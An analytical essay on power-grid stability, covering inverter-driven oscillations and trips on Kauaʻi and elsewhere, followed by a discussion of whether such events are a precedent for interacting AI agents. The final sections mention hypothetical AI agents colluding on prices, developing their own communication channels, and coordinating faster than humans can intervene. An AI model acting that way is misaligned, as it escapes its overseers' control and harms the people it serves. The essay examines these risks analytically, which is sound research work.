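Both outcomes occurred on Kauaʻi in January 2024, when a wrong protection setting left a fault uncleared for several seconds. As the fault spread to all three phases, two grid-forming plants held their currents at about 1.1 and 1.2 times the rated value. When the voltage fell further, the first plant tripped within a few cycles, possibly because of overcurrent. The second stayed connected for another five seconds, as the local rules required, with the voltage at about 20 percent of normal. All generation on the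 island eventually tripped. The first plant's owner has since installed a fix. Hoke and colleagues warn, however, that ride-through may be especially hard for grid-forming inverters because their controls resist voltage changes, which makes it harder to limit the current.

### Two trips of the same generator on Kauaʻi

At 5:30 a.m. on 21 November 2021, Kauaʻi's largest generator was supplying 26.1 megawatts, about 60 percent of demand, when an internal failure tripped it. Four battery plants raised their combined output by about 25 megawatts. *Analysis of November 21, 2021, Kaua'i Island Power System 18–20 Hz Oscillations* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the plants began to respond within 50 milliseconds and stopped the fall in frequency within 1.5 seconds. Turbine governors would have been too slow to keep the island's grid running.

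The oscillation that accompanied the fast response repeatedly pushed the frequency below 59.2 Hz for a few milliseconds at a time, and a load-shedding relay disconnected 1.7 megawatts of demand. The utility considered this disconnection a malfunction. Recordings showed that plants 1 and 2, which were both grid-following and used inverters from the same manufacturer, were feeding the oscillation. Plant 3, also grid-following, and plant 4, the island's only grid-forming plant at the time, contributed little.

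Hoke and colleagues found that four conditions together made the grid unstable: a delay in measuring frequency, a fast phase-locked loop, a strong response to frequency changes, and a grid weakened by the loss of the generator. At 19 Hz, a lag of 26 milliseconds is half a cycle, which is enough to make an inverter's response to frequency amplify the swing. In *Dynamic droop specifications for Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Resources* (2026), a simulated inverter modified to reproduce the Kauaʻi oscillation had this lag at about 19 Hz.

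A rule intended to stabilise the frequency contributed to the oscillation. The utility required plants to respond within 50 milliseconds, and according to Dong and colleagues, plants 1 and 2 used fast phase-locked loops to meet that limit. In simulations, reducing the loops' gain from 0.15 to 0.10 damped the oscillation, and the plants still met the limit.

The utility first weakened the plants' response to frequency by raising their droop constant from 3 to 4 percent. The droop constant is the percentage fall in frequency at which a plant would raise its output by its full rating. With the new setting, a plant responds to a drop of 0.3 Hz by adding 12.5 percent of its rating instead of 16.7. In laboratory tests, Hoke and colleagues connected an inverter of the same model to a simulated grid based on Maui's. Either the new droop constant or the slower phase-locked loop removed most of the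 oscillation, but neither was enough when the simulated grid was very weak. Switching the inverter to grid-forming control eliminated the oscillation in the test they show, which used the strongest version of the simulated grid.

By August 2022, the utility and the owner had converted plant 1 to grid-forming control. The same generator tripped again on 2 April 2023.

| | 21 November 2021 | 2 April 2023 |
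|---|---|---|
| Time | 5:30 a.m. | 4:25 p.m. |
| Output lost | 26.1 MW | 26.2 MW |
| Grid-forming battery plants | 4 | 1 and 4 |
| Grid-following battery plants | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Diesel generation | None | One 9.8 MW generator |
| Output of large solar plants | None | About 2.6 MW |
| Lowest frequency | About 59.3 Hz, ignoring the oscillation | About 59.1 Hz |
| Oscillation at 18–20 Hz | About one minute | None |

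Hoke and colleagues call this strong experimental evidence for the conversion. The two trips alone would not justify that description, because more than the conversion had changed. The diesel generator made the grid stronger in 2023, and a weak grid was one of the four conditions for the oscillation. Plant 3's battery was also out of service. The droop constants may have differed too, since the comparison does not list them and the utility had described its change to 4 percent as temporary.

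The simulations greatly strengthen the case because they changed only one plant at a time. Converting any one of plants 1, 2 and 3 to grid-forming mode stabilised the simulated grid, even though plant 3 had not been driving the oscillation. A grid-forming plant steadies the voltage that nearby plants measure, so it can help a grid-following plant elsewhere on the island. Simulating the 2023 trip with plant 1 still in grid-following mode would show whether the diesel generator alone could have prevented the oscillation.

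### How far one island's result carries

Kauaʻi's peak demand is about 82 megawatts, less than that of many individual data centres. Its utility can change a plant's droop constant remotely, which few other utilities can do, and the plant owner and manufacturer took part in the investigation. A continental grid has thousands of plants from many manufacturers, and losing one generator rarely removes more than a few percent of its supply.

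The Kauaʻi result probably applies best to weak areas of large grids, such as West Murray, where grid-following inverters also oscillated at nearly 20 Hz. Plants there face similar physics even though the national frequency hardly changes. Local EMT studies would need to determine how many grid-forming plants such an area needs, and where. The result is little evidence about failures that had nothing to do with a weak grid. For example, a grid-forming wind farm with a limit of two voltage dips would still stop at the third.

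Grid-forming plants can also interact with one another. Plants 1 and 4, which use different control designs, once oscillated briefly at a low level, though Hoke and colleagues saw no threat to the grid. The utility has considered converting plant 2 but wants better ride-through first. It plans to add two more grid-forming batteries and a dedicated synchronous condenser, so it is not relying on inverters alone. Agora Energiewende's *How modern grids stay stable*, a survey of projects around the world published in September 2026, also describes several technical ways to keep a grid stable.

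The case for grid-forming control is fairly strong for new batteries, since they already store the energy it needs. pv magazine reports that ESIG recommends it for large new batteries to avoid costly upgrades later. It is harder to check what a manufacturer means by "grid-forming". A test first used in Hawaii connects the simulated plant to a load and a voltage source, then trips the source. The plant passes if it keeps the load's voltage up. NERC included part of the test in its specification, and grid operators in Australia, Texas and the American Midwest have adopted or proposed versions of it.

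### Wider limits and varied settings

Wider ride-through limits keep more plants connected, but staying connected through an abnormal voltage may damage a plant, and a destroyed plant cannot help during the next fault. Wider limits also do not increase the current that a plant's transistors can carry. Kauaʻi's rules, the most demanding that Hoke and colleagues know of in the United States, require plants to stay connected for two seconds with almost no voltage. Some plants there have still tripped during faults.

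However, many of the limits that caused large losses were not close to the point where equipment would be damaged. Wind farm owners in South Australia raised one limit from 5 voltage dips to 20 without new hardware, and British owners could make their relays eight times less sensitive to rate of change of frequency (RoCoF). The sensible default is to set each limit by what the equipment can withstand and require evidence for anything narrower. PRC-029's hardware exemption follows this principle if someone outside the manufacturer can examine the evidence.

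Giving plants different settings reduces the chance that they all trip at once, but planners then need to know and simulate each plant's setting. Whether this is worth the work depends on how each trip affects the grid. Germany's staggered shut-off frequencies work because each trip reduces a surplus of power. When the frequency is low, or when plants are absorbing reactive power to hold down a high voltage, each trip makes the next more likely. Staggered settings can then cause a cascade instead of one simultaneous loss, so a wide limit that every plant must meet protects the grid better.

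Variety in control design has a similar drawback. Plants 1 and 2 on Kauaʻi had similar controls and settings and oscillated together, so a mixture of designs might have weakened their combined push. But this similarity also made the problem easier to diagnose, since a model of a single inverter could reproduce it. With ten designs in one area, engineers would need ten accurate models and the cooperation of every manufacturer.

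## Whether grid events are a precedent for machine systems faster than people

Stock markets also depend on automatic systems that react before anyone can step in. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) used share prices to argue that speeding up such a system can produce a new kind of behaviour, which they called a machine ecology, because people can no longer intervene in real time. If power grids behave the same way, the pattern is less likely to come from something peculiar to markets, and grid failures could be a warning about other automated systems.

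### What the market study measured

The preprint *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) describes a search through share prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond. A crash was defined as a fall of more than 0.8 percent in which the price ticked down at least ten times in a row, and a spike as the equivalent rise. The search found 18,520 crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, an average of more than ten per trading day. One crash lasted 25 milliseconds.

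Johnson and colleagues compare these times with human reactions. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about one second to notice a cue and act on it. The sizes of events longer than a second closely followed a power law, as price movements over longer periods often do. Including shorter events broke this pattern, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. They interpret this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one in which machines alone set the price.

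Their model explains the transition by crowding. It has N traders, human or automatic, who all watch the same record of the last m price movements. Each trader uses whichever of its strategies has recently done best. The number of different strategies per trader is

η = 2^(m+1) / N

Large price movements are rare when η is above 1, because few traders share a strategy, but when η is below 1, whole groups use the same strategy and push the price in the same direction together. With 100 traders and m = 7, there are 256 strategies and η is 2.56. With m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, or about six traders per strategy. The model's formulas give typical price fluctuations of about 8 units in the first case and between 14 and 20 in the second. Johnson and colleagues link the crowded case to machines because a very fast trading program has to be simple and can't process a long record. In a University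 of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson calls such a group a "cyber mob".

The match with human reaction times is suggestive, but the price data do not show who traded. Johnson and colleagues accept that testing other explanations may require that information. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), a later statistical study, describes the causes as disputed and mentions human traders' behaviour as a possible cause.

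### The argument from power grids

The preprint suggests that the same transition could occur in other systems that operate near the limits of human response. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, extends the idea to driverless cars, drones and the brain, but does not mention power grids. An argument for adding them needs four premises:

1. The devices on a grid affect one another.
2. They do so faster than people can intervene.
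3. The people who designed and set the devices did not foresee their joint behaviour.
4. The lesson carries over to other automated agents.

Even if all four are true, grids can provide evidence about how an all-machine system fails, but not about a threshold at which a system becomes all-machine. Relays were clearing faults faster than any operator could long before inverters became common, so there was no recent moment when machines took over the first second of a disturbance. Grids now have far more devices, software sets much of their behaviour, and many grids have less inertia to slow a disturbance.

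### Whether the devices affect one another

Many of the largest losses were common-cause responses. Inverters in California misread the same distorted wave, and wind turbines in South Australia counted the same voltage dips. If each device would have tripped regardless of what the others did, the event was the same mistake repeated many times, and describing the devices as an ecology does not help explain it.

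But in other cases the devices clearly affected one another. Simulations support this for the loss of South Australia's link to Victoria, the RoCoF trips in Britain and the oscillation on Kauaʻi. The evidence is much weaker for the North American solar losses.

Grids are fairly similar to the market model even when their devices respond to a common cause. The model's traders watch the same prices rather than responding directly to one another. They crowd into the same strategy, and their combined orders change the next price everyone sees. In South Australia, the wind farms similarly responded to the same voltage dips before their combined loss tripped the link to Victoria. Both systems can fail because too many traders or devices follow the same rule, even before any of them has affected another.

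The premise is therefore true of some grid events, but often only from the second step onwards. The total loss in an event may overstate how dangerous interactions are, since much of it may have come from the shared response.

### Whether people could have intervened

Several of the events built up over minutes or hours. Spanish operators had been struggling with the voltage all morning, and the plants at Khavda oscillated for minutes before they tripped. People had also chosen the relay settings and operating limits months or years earlier. On this view, focusing on the speed of the last few seconds draws attention away from the slow human decisions that went wrong.

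Early disturbances are a useful warning only if operators can tell what they will lead to, and in Spain the measures against the oscillations raised the voltage. Once the last large trips began, Spain and South Australia lost synchronism with their neighbours within seconds. Nobody in a control room could have diagnosed the problem and acted in that time.

The market study's one-second threshold is too short for a grid because it is based on a person noticing a single cue and making a single move. A grid operator has to work out what has failed and then instruct a power station, which needs time to respond. In Britain, load shedding began 76 seconds after the lightning strike, which was still too soon for the operators to step in. A better threshold is the time people need to understand and correct the particular problem, which for grids is usually minutes.

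The objection about settings is correct, but it applies equally to markets, where people write the trading programs. People therefore control such systems mainly through what they decide beforehand. This makes the third premise especially important, because those decisions help only if someone can predict their combined effect.

### Whether anyone foresaw the joint behaviour

What people knew before an event varied widely.

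| Behaviour | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|
| Wind turbines stopping after repeated dips, South Australia, 2016 | The manufacturer had designed the limit at AGL's wind farms, but neither AGL nor AEMO knew of it |
| Inverters tripping on a false frequency, California, 2016 | Apparently nobody had predicted it |
| Small generators tripping on RoCoF, Britain, 2019 | The industry knew, and had begun paying owners to change the settings three months earlier |
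| Battery plants oscillating at 18 to 20 Hz, Kauaʻi, 2021 | Apparently nobody had predicted it, and the utility's model could not reproduce it |
| Data centres leaving the grid after repeated dips, Virginia, 2026 | NERC had explained a similar loss in the same area two years earlier |

The British and Virginian cases count against treating grid events as a precedent for machine systems faster than people. In both, engineers understood the danger but had not yet removed it, a kind of failure familiar in any industry.

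The South Australian blackout is harder to classify. Each turbine behaved as the company that designed it would have expected, but foreseeing the blackout also required knowing the limits at other owners' wind farms, the likely sequence of faults and the strength of the link to Victoria. No one had all of this information. The joint behaviour could still have been foreseen, because the missing information was a setting that someone could have written down and sent to AEMO.

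*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that a group shows but none of its members shows alone. The definition excludes mere accumulation. By that definition, the first loss of wind power in South Australia was accumulation. The West Murray oscillation comes closer to emergence, although part of the problem there was in the individual plants.

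In most of the events, the people responsible for the whole grid had not predicted how it would behave, which is enough to make the events worrying. But this does not show that the combined behaviour of many simple devices is unpredictable. In several cases, engineers reproduced the behaviour in a simulation once they had the right settings and models.

### Whether the lesson carries over to AI agents

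Relays and inverters follow fixed rules. They do not learn from the last fault, bargain with their neighbours or try to guess what another device will do. Many of the risks that Hammond and colleagues describe depend on these abilities. Their three main types of failure involve agents with goals of a kind that a relay does not have: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that ought to compete.

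Owners of grid equipment have conflicting interests, since tripping early protects one plant but harms the rest of the grid. People and companies work out these conflicts slowly, through contracts and regulations, and the devices carry out the result in milliseconds. AI agents that negotiate for their users could both work out the conflicts and carry out the results at machine speed. Grid events provide no evidence about how that would turn out.

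Learning also makes prediction harder. Hammond and colleagues distinguish systems with fixed rules from systems whose rules change as the agents adapt. An investigator can replay a grid event with one relay disabled because the other relays will follow the same rules as before. If the devices had been learning during the event, the replay would also have to reproduce what each had learned, and last month's test results might no longer apply. The physics of the grid is also well understood, whereas no comparable equations describe how a message from one AI agent affects another.

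More capable controllers could prevent some of the failures in this record and add others that no relay could produce. For example, a more capable controller might have recognised the false frequency readings in California as impossible and ignored them. The fact that simple devices can cause a blackout together therefore does not show that more capable ones must be at least as dangerous.

Grid events are most useful as a precedent for the risks of shared designs. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of underlying models to power many AI agents, which could then share weaknesses. They also note that traders with similar strategies may all sell at once in response to the same signal. Hundreds of inverters with the same setting behaved in a very similar way when they measured the same fault. The comparison is imperfect because copies of an AI model may act differently if they have different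 instructions and information, while inverters with the same setting and input will act alike.

Grid events are therefore a precedent for the fairly narrow claim that automated devices that each pass their own tests can fail together within seconds, especially if they share a design and a signal. This can happen without intelligence or bad intentions. The claim supports testing AI agents in groups before people rely on them. Grid events provide little evidence about how often such failures will occur, or about deception and collusion.

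### When speed is the remedy

The same record contains plenty of evidence in favour of fast automation, including cases where control room operators could not have acted quickly enough. In Britain, automatic reserves stopped the first fall in frequency and load shedding stopped the second. On Kauaʻi, batteries made up for the loss of the island's largest generator.

The choice of cases is also biased. Investigators write long reports about the faults that spread, but many other faults, such as the one two minutes before the British outage, end when a relay disconnects a line. A list of blackouts cannot show how often fast automation fails, because the list leaves out nearly all the times the automation works.

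Grid experience also bears on whether well-chosen delays might make fast networks more stable, a question Johnson raised about markets. In 2016, American regulators allowed a stock exchange to add a delay of 350 microseconds, by sending signals through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. Johnson pointed out that nobody knew how such delays would affect the market as a whole.

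In one half-second of trading in the shares of Suncor, an energy company, delayed prices reached the market in three batches, and the price changed suddenly within a few milliseconds after each one. Johnson's explanation is that programs which could see only the slower data mistook each batch for a burst of new activity. A single example cannot prove this, but it shows why delays at different places may not be independent.

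A delay is useful before an irreversible action such as a trip, but often harmful inside a control that continuously corrects an error. A delay before tripping stopped the false frequency trips in California, while a delay in measuring frequency helped to sustain the oscillation on Kauaʻi. Slowing every machine to human speed would therefore make a grid less safe.

### Perrow's account of normal accidents

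Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) offers an explanation of such failures that does not depend on machines being faster than people. Perrow, a sociologist, called a system tightly coupled if it has little slack, so that one process quickly affects the next and nobody can pause it. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot readily see. He argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however carefully people run it. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure.

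Power grids are tightly coupled because supply has to match demand at every instant. Perrow classed them as tightly coupled but thought their interactions were mostly simple and predictable. Inverters and small generators have arguably made those interactions more complex. Loss-of-mains relays can detect a disconnection only indirectly, controllers affect one another through the voltage, and plants with different owners share hidden settings. Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents by adding new interactions, and Britain's loss-of-mains relays are a good example.

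Perrow's theory explains the morning of the Spanish blackout better than the machine-ecology thesis does. Operators had time to act, but solving one problem made another worse. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which prompted much of Perrow's work, operators had hours and still misunderstood what was happening. More time does not solve the problem if operators cannot see how the parts of the system are interacting.

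Perrow's pessimism fits the grid events less well. A change of settings was apparently enough to keep the most sensitive South Australian wind farms connected through later faults, and such a small change should not have worked so easily if these accidents were unavoidable. Perrow could answer that fixing one hidden interaction leaves others in place, and the series of different failures since 2016 gives that answer some support. Testing it would require knowing whether serious grid failures are becoming more or less frequent as engineers correct their causes, and a handful of well-known events is not enough to show that.

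### Power grids in writing on AI agents

Research on the risks of interacting AI agents contains little about power grids. In their report, Hammond and colleagues mention grids only in passing. They include smart energy grids among the networks that AI is beginning to enter, and cite blackouts as an example of network failure that does not involve AI. They also list grids, along with financial markets and battlefields, as places where interacting systems could become unstable. In footnotes, they note that the power line most likely to bring down a network need not be the largest or the most heavily loaded, and cite a study in which coordinated misinformation about energy use could destabilise a grid.

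None of the 13 case studies in the report by Hammond and colleagues is a grid event. The report's main example of fast machines destabilising one another is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. They note that, according to later studies, high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The crash therefore raises the same difficulty as many grid events, in which an outside shock came first and the machines made it worse.

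Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, give grids a much larger role. One of their two scenarios is a smart grid run partly by AI agents, where they warn that a mistake could cause a widespread blackout. The scenario is hypothetical and deals largely with agents that trade energy and might follow one another, collude on prices or develop their own ways of communicating. These dangers differ from those that relays and inverters have already caused, so past blackouts are little evidence for the scenario.

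Expert surveys add opinions but no cases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes cascading failures in its definition of multi-agent risks. One respondent feared that agents would coordinate and exploit weaknesses "faster than humans can intervene", while another saw multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a risk in themselves.

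Grid events could give this research real failures with detailed recordings, known settings and simulations of what would have happened otherwise, which it mostly lacks. They also show a problem with one of its proposals. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require interacting AI systems to pause when their behaviour passes certain limits, as exchanges halt trading during a crash. Unlike a market, a grid cannot stop for a few minutes without cutting off its customers, and AI agents controlling any process that has to keep running would face the same problem.
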